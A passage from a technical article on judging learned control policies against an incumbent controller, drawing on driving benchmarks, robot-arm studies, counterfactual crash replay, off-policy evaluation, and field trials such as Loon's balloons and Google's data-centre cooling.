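This worst-case result applies when the learner doesn't know how the plant responds and can't experiment on it, and when the policy is "simple", meaning a smooth function of the present state with any random noise the same in every state. The result doesn't cover policies that commit to several actions at a time, or diffusion policies, which generate actions by removing noise step by step. If the plant is unstable on its own, no type of policy avoids the problem in the worst case. However, ordinary imitation avoids it, even in unstable plants, when the expert keeps the plant stable and the recordings cover a wide enough spread of states.

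In a simulation of their difficult plant, Simchowitz and colleagues found that ordinary imitation drifted badly, a diffusion policy did better, and executing actions in groups of eight did better still. Policies that took random actions or no action copied the expert least and produced larger errors at first, but they ended up with smaller errors than any learned policy because their errors did not accumulate.

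Because of the condition about spread, shadow mode provides less evidence about a new policy when the incumbent is better. A well-tuned incumbent holds the plant close to its target, so its log covers a narrow range of states and offers little evidence of how the new policy behaves outside that range.

### Path distance and driving scores

Measuring how much this matters in practice requires several policies with both open-loop and closed-loop results. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, by a group at Bosch, collects published results for learned driving systems. The closed-loop results come from Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short simulated routes. Its driving score multiplies the share of a route the car completes by a penalty factor for each infraction, such as 0.6 for hitting another vehicle.

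For seven systems, the group compared this score with the average distance between the planned path and the path a human drove. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if two orderings are the same, −1 if they are opposite and 0 if they are unrelated. A useful path measure should come out close to −1, since less distance should go with better driving. The group reports −0.36 with p = 0.43, meaning that a correlation at least this strong would turn up 43% of the time if the two were unrelated. (The seven pairs of numbers in the paper actually give about −0.14, which leads to the same conclusion.)

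Seven systems are too few to rule out much, though. A rough 95% interval around −0.36 runs from −0.88 to 0.54, so the data are compatible with a strong relation or none. Leaving out the system with by far the largest path error changes −0.14 to +0.37.

The group also tested a score from the NAVSIM benchmark, which checks what a planned four-second path would lead to. It is

NC × DAC × (5 × TTC + 2 × C + 5 × EP) / 12,

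where NC stands for avoiding collisions that are the car's fault, DAC for staying on the road, TTC for time to collision, C for comfort and EP for progress. A path that leaves the road scores zero however good the rest is. Among eight systems, the rank correlation between this score and the driving score was 0.90, with p = 0.002. The rough interval is still wide, from about 0.55 to 0.98.

The two correlations come from different samples, with only three systems in common. Path distance ranks those three in exactly the reverse order of their driving scores, while the NAVSIM score ranks them in the same order. This is suggestive, but three systems have only six possible orders, so it could be chance.

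Even with a correlation of 0.90, the open-loop score ranked some systems wrongly. SafeDrive scored best of the eight systems on avoiding collisions, staying on the road and time to collision. It came third on the open-loop score but fifth in closed-loop driving. The Bosch group says it drove too cautiously and lost points for slowness, which NAVSIM hardly penalizes. Progress alone had a correlation of 0.83 with the driving score, and collision avoidance only 0.45, partly because nearly all the systems did well on it. The driving score can vary by about five points between runs of the same system, so small gaps in either ranking mean little.

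The NAVSIM score depends only on whether a path would hit something, leave the road or make progress. It does not measure disagreement, because it ignores how far the path is from the human's. An engineer can calculate something similar from a shadow log by checking each proposed path against the recorded road and traffic.

Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, ran a much larger sample of 83 planners, 37 rule-based and 46 learned, in the nuPlan driving simulator. Average path distance had almost no correlation with the closed-loop score, but an extended version of the NAVSIM score correlated with it at 0.83.

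They then added a second stage to capture some of the effects of the policy's own actions. The planner first proposes a four-second path from a real scene. It then plans again from several other starting points near where the human driver ended up, using camera images generated by computer in advance. Starting points closer to the end of the planner's first path count for more. Multiplying the scores from the two stages raised the correlation to 0.89 and reduced the unexplained share of variation in closed-loop scores from 31% to 21%. The method needs about 13 planning decisions per scene, compared with 80 in the simulator. It predicts results in another simulator, but Cao and colleagues do not claim that it predicts results on real roads.

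One of their checks shows compounding error almost directly. A camera-based network trained on real images scored 62.3 on real scenes and 61.0 on computer-made images of the same scenes, but 44.2 from the shifted starting points. It recognised the road and other vehicles about equally well in both sets of computer-made images, so the drop came mainly from the unfamiliar position and not from poor image quality.

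### Matching the driver without seeing the road

A network called AD-MLP exposed another weakness of path distance. AD-MLP receives no images, only the car's own state and motion, yet it does exceptionally well on nuScenes, a popular collection of recorded driving. *iPad* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the fact that about 75% of the scenes in nuScenes are simple driving straight ahead. A network can predict without a camera that a car travelling steadily at 15 metres per second will probably be about 45 metres further on in three seconds.

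Suppose a blind network is 0.2 metres from the human path on straight roads and 1.4 metres away everywhere else, while a network with cameras is 0.4 metres away on straight roads and 0.8 elsewhere. If three quarters of the log is straight driving, both average 0.5 metres, even though only the network with cameras can stop for a pedestrian.

Logs of more varied or difficult driving can expose a very bad policy. In *DriveE2E* (2025), which covers a wider range of driving, AD-MLP had both the largest path error and the worst closed-loop driving. In Cao and colleagues' two-stage test on difficult scenes, a network that received only the car's own motion as input scored 14.1, compared with 54.5 for the best learned planner. Logs were less useful for choosing between good policies. In *DriveE2E*, VAD had the smallest path error, but UniAD drove best.

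Before trusting an average over a shadow log, engineers can therefore calculate the same average for a blind rule. If the blind rule's average is close to the learned policy's, the log is too easy for them to learn much from it.

A brief but serious error can also barely change the average. A steering error of 10 degrees that lasts one second can take a car off the road, but it adds only 0.03 degrees to the average error over a five-minute drive.

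This is a reason to keep the worst moments in a shadow log separate from the average. Separating them doesn't remove the underlying difficulty, because nobody knows where a policy will fail before it has driven.

### Why Waymo found that the two improve together

The strongest evidence for open-loop scores comes from Waymo. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained models of one design, with 900,000 to 118 million parameters, on up to 447,000 hours of human driving. As they used more computing power, with suitably larger models and more data, the error in predicting recorded motion and the distance from the recorded paths both fell steadily.

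They then gave the models control of a car in 30-second simulated scenarios, where some other road users reacted to it. The number of failed scenarios also fell as computing power rose, along a similar curve. Baniodeh and colleagues conclude that open-loop performance can be a good proxy for closed-loop performance.

Their definition of failure makes agreement between the two tests more likely. A scenario failed if the car caused a collision, or if it got much further or much less far than the human driver had. The last two conditions measure similarity to the human, as the open-loop test does. A model would fail if it sensibly waited much longer than the human did. The test is still closed-loop, since each model had to stay close to the human's progress for 30 seconds while its own mistakes affected what happened next.

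The Waymo and Bosch results can both be right. Waymo changed only the scale of training, and every measure improved with more of it. The Bosch group compared systems that also differed in their sensors, network designs and methods of choosing a path. These differences can change how well a car recovers from a mistake without changing how closely it matches a human in the log.

For example, suppose two versions of design A have path errors of 0.9 and 0.7 metres and complete 60% and 70% of their routes. Two versions of design B have errors of 0.6 and 0.4 metres but complete only 40% and 50%, because B recovers badly. Within each design, the version with the smaller error completes more routes. But ranking all four by path error would put the second version of B first, even though it completes 20 percentage points fewer routes than the second version of A.

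Falling disagreement therefore offers some reassurance when an engineer retrains the same policy on more data. It offers very little when the engineer is choosing between two suppliers, or when a seemingly minor change, such as giving the policy a longer memory, alters how it behaves outside the states the incumbent visits.

### Robot arms

Experiments with robot arms test this distinction more directly, because researchers can run hundreds of real attempts. The human demonstrator serves as the incumbent, and disagreement is the difference between the policy's actions and the demonstrator's on recordings not used in training.

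In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) trained 82 policies of four types, using between 12 and 200 demonstrations, to pick up a green ball with a low-cost arm and drop it in a basket. In 930 real attempts, policies with smaller action errors tended to succeed more often than others of the same type. Within each type, the rank correlation between error and success was between −0.23 and −0.88.

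Cowling's correlations support the Waymo result less than they appear to, because he found that the action error added little to knowing the number of demonstrations. More demonstrations both reduce the error and improve the robot's performance. For the policy type with the strongest correlation, −0.88, the number of demonstrations alone would have produced a correlation of about −0.89. Among policies of the same type trained on the same demonstrations, the action error had no reliable relation to success. The error indicated that a policy had learned from more data, which its maker could have found in the training settings.

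Policy types with larger errors tended to succeed more often. With 200 demonstrations, the correlation between error and success was +0.90, and the type with the smallest error succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts. This comparison has only five points, and a random ordering of five gives a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about 8% of the time. Cowling also scored actions further ahead for some types than for others, which favours types with short plans.

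One pair avoids the second problem. SmolVLA and π0.5, two policies that start from large pretrained models, had nearly the same error over the same 50 steps (4.98 and 5.11), but SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of attempts and π0.5 in 73%. Almost all of the difference came from attempts in which SmolVLA never moved the arm. When it did move the arm, it succeeded 71% of the time.

A demonstration can't show an arm that never starts moving, since the demonstrator always starts. Many recordings begin with a short pause, during which holding still is the correct action. The failure resembles that of a car that copies its driver by stopping at a red light and then never pulls away. When Cowling cut the pauses from the training data of another type of policy, success rose from 2 in 40 attempts to 34 in 70, an improvement that the action errors had not predicted. For SmolVLA attempts in which the arm did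 move, action error was a useful predictor of success, with a correlation of −0.81.

Cowling suggests a simple test for the missing case, which he hasn't yet tried. He would show the policy the opening images of a demonstration and check whether its proposed actions would move the arm within a second. The same check would work on a shadow log of a car or a valve, at any point where the incumbent is about to act after a long idle period.

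His study covers one task on one arm, under dimmer light than in the recordings. *From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity* (Abbas, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study, with 281 policies and about 1,700 real attempts to plug in a network cable with a five-fingered hand. The usual error on held-back recordings had no consistent relation to success. Of 67 measures calculated from recordings, five predicted success reliably, and only for 21 versions of one type of policy. All five measured how smooth and direct the policy's own predicted movement was. None of the 67 predicted whether the hand would grasp the plug, perhaps because grasps fail at the first touch and a recording can't show what contact a different hand movement would have made.

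An average error also counts unimportant moments as much as critical ones. A gripper can carry a bottle along many paths, but it has to close on the bottle's neck quite precisely. In *Critical Interval MSE*, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used an AI system to mark the critical parts of each recording, such as grasping and inserting, and measured the error only there, allowing for small differences in timing. Across 27 policies in simulation, the rank correlation between error and success strengthened from −0.61 to −0.87.

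They also grouped the policies by what differed between them. The last column shows how much success an engineer would lose by picking the policy with the smallest ordinary error instead of the best one.

| What differed | Policies | Correlation, whole recording | Correlation, critical parts | Success lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall design | 3 | −0.50 | −1.00 | 25.8 |
| Amount of training data | 5 | +0.90 | −0.70 | 9.2 |
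| Length of training | 5 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0 |
| Size of the part that outputs actions | 5 | −0.70 | −0.70 | 2.9 |
| Language and vision model inside | 4 | −0.40 | −1.00 | 0.8 |

Each group is tiny, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. Still, the second row is a reason not to read too much into the Waymo result. The five policies in that row shared one design and differed only in how much data they had learned from, yet ranking them by ordinary error almost exactly reversed their order of success. In Cowling's experiments, more data had reduced the error. Keeping the design fixed makes disagreement more likely to track success but doesn't guarantee that it will.

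Other studies are more favourable. *The Great March 100* (2026) found that smaller action errors clearly went with more success across three models on a large set of real robot tasks. *WorldToken* (2026) found the same general pattern among 50 simulated policies. All ten matched pairs improved on both measures when the training set grew, but small differences in error were a poor basis for ranking policies. In *CogWAM* (2026), the error tracked success as one policy trained, but the average error did not show how much the finished policy's success varied by task, from 20 out of 20 attempts at placing objects to 5 out of 20 at sorting blocks. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that a better way of representing actions reduced the prediction error on a real industrial arm but did not solve its drifting and stalling.

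The studies are reasonably consistent with each other if the policies in the favourable ones varied widely in overall quality. A policy that has learned almost nothing both disagrees with the demonstrator and fails. Among policies that have all learned the task, success often depends on something the recordings leave out, such as starting, making contact or recovering.

### Process control

No published study in process control seems to have compared a learned policy's disagreement in shadow mode with its later closed-loop results. The hotel trial has only shadow-mode data, because its learned policy has not yet moved a valve. The factory heating study compared a simulation with a real trial, but the policy had control in both.

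Results from one plant could hardly settle the matter. Disagreement might rank four policies perfectly, but a random ordering would be perfect or perfectly reversed one time in twelve. With five policies the chance falls to one in sixty, but few plant owners will let five policies of varying quality run their equipment. The evidence would have to come from many similar units, such as the hotel's, or from several sites.

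Process control may be easier than driving because many processes are slow and settle by themselves, and operators have time to step in. But the simple room model from the discussion of recording shows that this isn't enough. In that model, 90% of any temperature gap between the real room and an imaginary one under the policy's control remains after each five-minute cycle, and each extra percentage point of valve opening cools the room by 0.01 degrees.

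Suppose the incumbent holds the real room at a steady temperature, and three policies all propose a valve position 5 points wider. In the log, their disagreement is identical. They differ in how they would respond if the room became cooler:

- One keeps the valve 5 points wider whatever happens. The room settles half a degree cooler.
- One closes the valve by 10 points for each degree of cooling. The room settles a quarter of a degree cooler.
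- One opens the valve by another 10 points for each degree of cooling. The room loses 0.05 degrees every cycle, or 0.6 degrees in an hour, and keeps getting colder until the valve is fully open.

An engineer can tell the three policies apart without giving any of them control. The engineer lowers the temperature reading in a logged state by a degree, adjusts the other inputs to be consistent with it, and checks which way each policy would move the valve. Consistent changes are harder to construct for policies with 21 inputs and a memory, and may be practical only with a simulator.

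## Sorting disagreements into errors, improvements and harmless differences

The average disagreement over a log is a weak guide to how a policy will perform, so engineers also have to look at individual disagreements and decide which action was better, a process called *adjudication*. A log usually holds too many disagreements to examine one by one, so engineers review a sample, and a badly chosen sample or a leading question can reverse the result.

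### Choosing and presenting the cases

Before sampling, engineers should merge disagreements that are part of the same event. If a car makes ten decisions a second and disagrees with its driver for three seconds, those thirty disagreements count as one event.

They then group the events by situation, such as the manoeuvre, the weather or the type of equipment, so that common situations do not crowd out rare ones. They sample at random within each group because the largest disagreements are not necessarily the worst. In the one-number system described earlier, the optimal policy and the policy that diverged were equally far from the incumbent.

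A reviewer sees the situation and the two proposed actions, labelled A and B in random order. The recording should stop at the moment of decision, because the next few seconds would reveal which action the incumbent took and how it turned out. A good outcome can make a bad decision look right, since a driver who runs a red light usually doesn't crash. After giving a verdict, the reviewer can watch the rest and give a second one, because the rest may show a reason for acting that only a human incumbent knew about. Engineers should keep both verdicts.

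Reviewers can sometimes tell which controller chose an action even when the labels are hidden. For example, a PI loop tends to move a valve in small steps, while a learned policy may jump. Engineers can check for this by asking reviewers to guess which controller chose each action. If they guess right much more than half the time, the comparison is not blind.

The reviewer chooses one of four verdicts: "learned better", "incumbent better", "both acceptable" or "both wrong". The last two cover the many disagreements that have no winner, where forcing the reviewer to pick one does more harm than one might expect.

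### From 200 verdicts to 100,000 decisions

Suppose a log contains 100,000 approaches to road junctions, each with one decision, to slow down or carry on. The learned policy and the driver disagree in 2,000 of them. Reviewers judge one in ten disagreements from every group, 200 in all.

| Verdict | In the sample | Estimate for all 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Both acceptable | 120 | 1,200 |
| Learned better | 50 | 500 |
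| Incumbent better | 30 | 300 |
| Both wrong | 0 | 0, but possibly up to about 30 |

Only the 80 decided cases bear on which controller is better. If neither were better overall, each case would be like a coin toss, and 80 tosses split at least as unevenly as 50 to 30 about 3% of the time (*sign test*, p = 0.03). This is moderate evidence for the learned policy, but changing a single verdict, to 49 against 31, raises p to about 0.06.

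Suppose the reviewers had to pick a winner every time, and in the 120 harmless cases they picked the incumbent's more familiar action two times out of three. The incumbent would gain 80 votes and the learned policy 40, making the total 110 to 90 in favour of the incumbent, even though the controllers had not changed.

The test also assumes that the cases are independent. If the 80 verdicts had come from 16 events of five decisions each, the real split would be 10 events to 6. A split at least that uneven occurs by chance 45% of the time, so the verdicts would provide almost no evidence.

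Even a convincing sign test would not show that the policy is safe to release. About 300 decisions in the full log would have been worse under the learned policy, though with a sample of this size the true number could be roughly 200 to 400. The net change is an improvement in 0.2% of the logged decisions, which is far more precise than the range of −2 to +2 percentage points that the disagreement rate alone allows. But it counts a slightly late brake and a cyclist's death as one error each, even though 500 smoother approaches would not make up for the death.

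If one of the 2,000 disagreements would have killed someone, a sample of one in ten has only a 10% chance of including it. Engineers should therefore review some groups in full. If a pedestrian or cyclist was nearby in 100 of the disagreements, reviewing all of them instead of ten takes only 90 more verdicts. When engineers scale up the results, they should count each verdict from that group once and each of the others ten times. Reviewers should also record how serious the worse action could have been, so that the final report contains more than a single count.

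The 98,000 agreements need checking too. If reviewers check 300 of them at random and find no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 in 300, or 1%, by the rule that Wachenfeld applied to accident-free driving. That would be 980 mistakes that both controllers made, more than three times the estimated number of new mistakes among the disagreements. Lowering that upper limit to 98 mistakes would take about 3,000 reviews without a mistake. To find mistakes caused by a shared faulty input, reviewers also need information that the controllers lacked, such as footage from a second camera.

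### Asking experts

An expert can judge many cases in a minute or two without a model of the machine, and will usually notice when a proposal is absurd. The main weakness is that experts tend to prefer familiar actions. Operators who have run a distillation column the same way for years may mark anything else as a mistake, and hiding which controller proposed each action doesn't help much if they recognise their own practice.

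In *VP-AutoTest*, Cui, Fang and colleagues (2025) describe something similar in test cars, where safety drivers who don't trust the software take over more often than they need to. They cite statistics in which drivers, rather than system failures, started 77% of takeovers. That figure doesn't measure how often drivers take over unnecessarily, because it also includes takeovers that prevented a crash just in time.

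Engineers can measure reviewers' bias toward familiar actions by mixing in cases whose answer the engineers already know, including equal numbers where the familiar and unfamiliar actions are better. Reviewers who do well only when the familiar action is better are judging by familiarity. Bringing in reviewers from another site also helps, as does having at least two people judge each case.

Experts are least useful for judging disagreements when the consequences take time to appear. Few people could tell from one screen of readings whether opening a valve to 55% instead of 40% would have made a room more comfortable an hour later.

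### Simulating what would have followed

A simulation can trace consequences further ahead than a reviewer can imagine them, but the result depends on how the simulated surroundings respond. Cui and colleagues built a test platform that combines real and simulated vehicles. One of its functions, *parallel deduction testing*, helps assess whether a safety driver's takeover was needed. When the driver takes control of the real car, the platform sends the scene at that moment to a traffic simulator, where the driving software continues in a virtual car among simulated traffic.

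Cui and colleagues describe one such case, in which a car was turning left at a T-junction across the path of an oncoming vehicle. The safety operator took over, slowed down and let the other vehicle pass at 19 kilometres an hour. In the simulation, the software braked less than the operator had and completed the turn while the oncoming vehicle slowed to let it through. They conclude that the takeover was inappropriate.

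That conclusion depends on the simulated driver giving way. Another test on the same platform, with different driving software, had an oncoming vehicle speed up from 9 to 12 kilometres an hour to go through the junction first, and the car turning left failed to yield. If the driver at the T-junction had also sped up, the operator's caution might have prevented a crash. One case with one simulated response can't settle which response was more likely.

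Cui and colleagues checked the platform against real driving in five kinds of scenario, and the movements were strongly correlated, at 0.985 or higher. Small differences can still change what happens. In a junction test with three real and three virtual vehicles, a real car braked more gently than it had in pure simulation, which made another car stop suddenly in the middle of the junction.

Waymo had already applied the same idea to a whole year of testing. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, cover 6.1 million miles that its cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with trained operators on board. For each disengagement, Waymo simulated what would have happened without it:

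1. The same version of the software continues from the car's recorded position and speed, using the recorded sensor data.
2. The computer checks whether the simulated car ever overlaps with the recorded position of another road user.
3. If it does, a model of human collision avoidance replaces that road user's recorded movement, because a real person would have reacted to the car.
4. If the two still touch, analysts classify the contact by how likely it is to injure someone, based on the object, speed and angle.

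More than 99.9% of the disengagements led to no contact. The remaining cases produced 29 simulated contacts, none of which Waymo expected to cause severe or life-threatening injuries. If 29 contacts are less than 0.1% of the total, there must have been more than 29,000 disengagements, or at least one every 210 miles. Nearly all of them were harmless by this test, so a raw count of disengagements would have been a very poor estimate of the number of crashes avoided. (No contact is a low standard, though. A car that frightens a pedestrian or blocks a junction also passes.)

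The verdict can depend on the third step. Suppose the simulated car brakes from 15 metres per second to a stop, another car follows 20 metres behind at the same speed, and both brake equally hard. If the following driver reacts in 1.2 seconds, the cars end up two metres apart. If the reaction takes 1.5 seconds, they collide. For simplicity, Schwall and colleagues used one fixed response for each situation, though they acknowledge that real people vary. An engineer can get a more informative result than a yes or no by running the same scene with a range of reaction times and reporting the share of runs that end in a collision.

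### Which crashes to replay, and from what moment

Waymo has also replayed crashes that did not involve its cars. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) reconstructed 72 of the fatal crashes that occurred in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. They then replaced one human driver at a time with Waymo's software, which gave 91 simulations.

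In 52 of these, the software replaced the driver who had made the first unexpected move, such as running a red light. It avoided every crash, but this was the easier test, because software that obeys the signal never creates the situation. In the other 39, it replaced the driver who had to respond. It prevented 82% of those crashes and made another 10% less severe. In the remaining 8%, another vehicle hit the car from behind, as in the original crash.

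Human driving ended in a death in every case in this test, so the only possible verdicts are "learned better" and "both wrong". The sample can't include cases in which a person would have driven safely and the software would have crashed. The results are therefore evidence about how many human mistakes the software would correct, but not about how many new ones it would make. Scanlon and colleagues warn against treating the study as a comprehensive estimate of safety. They also ran each simulation with a single outcome and did not model the uncertainty in the reconstructions.

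Many of the original drivers were impaired, which makes them a weak standard. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, a follow-up by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, compared the software with a model of a sober driver who is always watching the hazard. Across 16 conflicts, the software prevented 12 crashes and the model driver prevented 10. The model driver enters each conflict at the speed the software had chosen, so the comparison covers only the emergency response and ignores whether a human would have slowed down earlier or been going too fast.

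A collision in 2026 showed how much the starting point of a comparison matters. On 23 January, a child ran into the road from behind a tall parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, and a Waymo car hit her. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before contact, while by the company's model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14. Philip Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety specialist, replied in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that a careful driver would have adjusted to the chaos of school drop-off beforehand or taken another route.

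Both claims can be true. If the model driver had approached at 12 miles an hour instead of 17, with the child appearing at the same distance and the driver reacting and braking in the same way, the impact would have been at about 7 miles an hour or less. Most of Waymo's advantage over the model would disappear. The choice of speed half a street earlier, when the car and a careful driver differed by only a few miles an hour, may have been the decision that mattered. An engineer replaying a disagreement should therefore start from when the two controllers began to differ, even slightly, rather than from when the alarm went off.

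### Estimating value from the log

*Off-policy evaluation* estimates how well a policy would have performed by using recordings made while something else was in control. No simulator is needed. One method, *importance sampling*, gives each recorded run a weight:

w = the product, over all steps, of π(a | s) / b(a | s),

where π(a | s) and b(a | s) are the probabilities that the learned policy and the incumbent choose the recorded action a in state s. The estimate is the average of each run's total reward multiplied by its weight. If the incumbent opens a valve wide in 20% of visits to some state and the learned policy would do so in 60%, each recorded wide opening counts three times.

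This works only if the incumbent sometimes does what the learned policy would do. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) points out that most industrial controllers always choose the same action in the same state. If the hotel's loop always chooses 40% in a given state and the learned policy proposes 55%, the weight is zero, so the method discards the cases the engineers want to judge. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) reports that existing estimators fail drastically under such incumbents. Its remedy relies on randomness in people's clicks on a web page, and a valve has no obvious equivalent.

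Long runs make the problem worse, because a single mismatch can remove the whole run. A policy that matches the hotel's loop in 99% of five-minute cycles, with mismatches occurring at random, would match it for the entire day on only about 6% of days.

In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) used hospital records from 3,855 patients to evaluate a learned policy for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. On average, only 25 patients had received exactly the treatments the policy recommended, and their stays were unusually short. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment matched the treatment of only 167 patients. One estimator ranked a policy of never treating anyone above all the others, because the patients who had received no treatment were already less ill.

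Engineers can check for this before trusting an estimate by computing the *effective sample size*, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. If one run out of 100 has a weight of 50 and the others have 0.5 each, the effective sample size is about four. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026), which is about choosing who receives a limited resource, uses this number to rank estimates in advance by how risky they are.

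Another remedy is to make the incumbent vary its actions a little and record the probability of each action. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) proves that if nothing is known about the policy to be tested, choosing every action with equal probability gives the best worst-case accuracy. It also warns that this means taking many bad actions during recording. Plant owners wouldn't set valves at random, but they might accept varying a cooling valve by up to three percentage points. The resulting log could support estimates for policies that stay within three points of the loop's setting, but not for one that proposes 15 points more.

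*Fitted Q-evaluation* does not need the incumbent's probabilities. It trains a function Q(s, a) to predict the total reward from taking action a in state s and letting the learned policy control everything afterwards. For each recorded step, the computer moves the prediction closer to

r + γ × Q(s′, π(s′)),

where r is the reward received, s′ the next state, γ the discount factor and π(s′) the action that the learned policy proposes there. It repeats this over the whole log until the predictions settle. To adjudicate one disagreement, an engineer can subtract the Q of the incumbent's action from the Q of the policy's.

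*RoboFQE* (Deng, Shin and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to robots that work from camera images. On a real arm that stacked blocks, it estimated the success rates of three policies, which ranged from 33% to 81%. The average error was 7.5% of the true value, compared with 10.3% to 24.5% for three systems that generate video of what the robot would see and do. In simulation, on tasks of up to 520 steps, the error was 5.6%, while the video systems were all off by more than 50%. Small mistakes in generated video build up from frame to frame, which Q-evaluation avoids because it never generates a run.

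Those recordings, which came from human demonstrators and a separate learned policy, were more varied than most shadow logs. The estimates were less accurate when the recordings contained few examples of the situation. In a test with chains of five tasks, the policy completed all five 76% of the time, but the estimate was 54%, because the data contained few examples of a robot starting the later tasks.

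The log of a single well-tuned incumbent covers even fewer actions. If the hotel's loop always chose 40% in some state, the data support a prediction for 40%, but the prediction for 55% depends on how the network extrapolates. Gottesman and colleagues encountered this problem when their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the records linked treatment with bad results and contained almost no evidence about what happens without it. An intensive-care doctor would have rejected the recommendation at once, which is a good reason to use expert review alongside a value estimate.

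Old data can also mislead. The process-control survey notes that historical records no longer describe a plant whose equipment has worn or whose operation has changed, and concludes that the field needs better methods before it can rely on off-policy evaluation. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers robotics, says these estimates can help in choosing between policies but don't validate behaviour that the log doesn't support. Value estimates are therefore most reliable for judging small departures from the incumbent in well-recorded situations, and least reliable for the large departures that could bring the biggest gains or losses.

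### Why outcomes alone mislead

Engineers cannot reliably replace these three methods by checking whether things went better when the incumbent happened to do what the learned policy proposed. In the hotel, the two controllers probably agree in empty rooms on mild days and differ in crowded rooms on hot days. Guests in hot, crowded rooms complain more whichever controller is in charge, so complaints would rise with disagreement even if the learned policy were useless.

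Medical researchers have disputed this kind of evidence. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017) plotted patients' death rate against the gap between the dose a doctor gave and the dose their algorithm recommended. Among moderately ill patients, deaths were lowest where the gap was zero, which they took as a sign that the policy might be valid. Gottesman and colleagues, who included Komorowski, drew the same plot for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Both produced the same U-shaped curve, and for one of the two drugs the three policies were indistinguishable. Sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often, and most of the recommended doses were small, so a large gap mainly meant that the patient was very sick. *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement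 Learning* (2022) still presents lower mortality at smaller gaps as evidence that following the algorithm could save lives.

Before engineers treat such a plot as support for a learned policy, they can easily run the same check on their plant's log by redrawing the plot for a rule nobody would use, such as keeping every cooling valve shut. If the curve barely changes, it reflects which rooms were hard to cool and is weak evidence about the policy.

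## Field trials in which the learned policy departed from the incumbent

A field trial measures what a departure from the incumbent leads to, provided the incumbent is also run under similar conditions. Expert reviews, simulations and value estimates only predict it. Few learned policies are tested in the field. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues cite a survey in which only 11% of the studies of learned building control included a test in a real building. In nearly all the trials below, a disagreement alarm would have gone off, whether the departure turned out well or badly.

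### Balloons over the Pacific

Loon, a sister company of Google, used balloons 15 to 20 kilometres up to provide internet access. The balloons could only climb, sink or hold their height, so they travelled by finding a height where the wind blew the right way. In Loon's main test, the goal was to stay within 50 kilometres of a chosen location.

The incumbent, StationSeeker, was a program that Loon's engineers had refined by hand for years. The learned controller trained on tens of millions of hours of simulated flight. Bellemare and colleagues published the results in *Nature* in 2020. Candido, who was Loon's chief technology officer and had helped build StationSeeker, gives the company's account in *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020).

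In July 2019, Loon flew one balloon with the learned controller and one with StationSeeker over Peru, and the learned controller stayed closer to its target throughout. Two balloons were too few to show much, so Loon ran a longer test over the Pacific, at a location where StationSeeker already performed very well. Over 39 days, a newer version of the learned controller steered a group of balloons for nearly 3,000 flight hours in total. It kept them in range more often than StationSeeker did and used less power.

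StationSeeker headed straight for the target, often overshot it and had to turn back. The learned controller closed in less often and more slowly, and it drifted as passively as it could inside the circle. This saved battery power for bigger manoeuvres when a balloon left the circle.

A disagreement alarm would have gone off whenever StationSeeker changed height and the learned controller did not. The log would have looked rather like that of the robot arm that never starts moving, because in both cases the policy does nothing while the incumbent acts. For a balloon, it takes hours of flight to find out whether doing nothing was a mistake.

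Osprey notes in *Autonomous balloons take flight with AI* that disturbances from high latitudes reached the tropics during the flights and probably made the task easier. Elsewhere, a balloon is less likely to find opposing winds within its range of heights. The favorable winds could have helped both controllers, so they are more a reason to doubt that the learned controller would do as well elsewhere than to doubt that it beat StationSeeker.

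Loon put the learned controller into regular service before closing in 2021, and researchers now use that controller as a benchmark. *High-Altitude Balloon Station-Keeping with First Order Model Predictive Control* (Pasetsky, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared it in a public simulator with a planner that needs no training. The planner uses a model of the balloon and the winds to search for a good sequence of climbs and descents, carries out the first few, and then plans again. It needed more computing during the flight but kept balloons in range up to 24% longer, or 1.8 hours more a day, which implies about 7.5 hours a day for the learned controller and 9.3 for the planner. The learned controller had beaten a carefully tuned incumbent but evidently still had a lot of room for improvement, at least in simulation.

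### Google's data centres

In 2016, operators and hand-written rules controlled the cooling of Google's data centres. Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, trained neural networks on the centres' sensor records to recommend better settings. They tested the recommendations at one live data centre by switching them on and off, and reported a consistent 40% cut in the energy used for cooling. Their graph covers only one day, which they call typical, and shows the centre's energy overhead dropping when the recommendations come on and jumping back when they go off. Switching back helps rule out the weather as the cause, because the weather is unlikely to reverse at the same moment. However, *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that later researchers criticised the 40% claim because it lacked peer review and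 others could not reproduce it.

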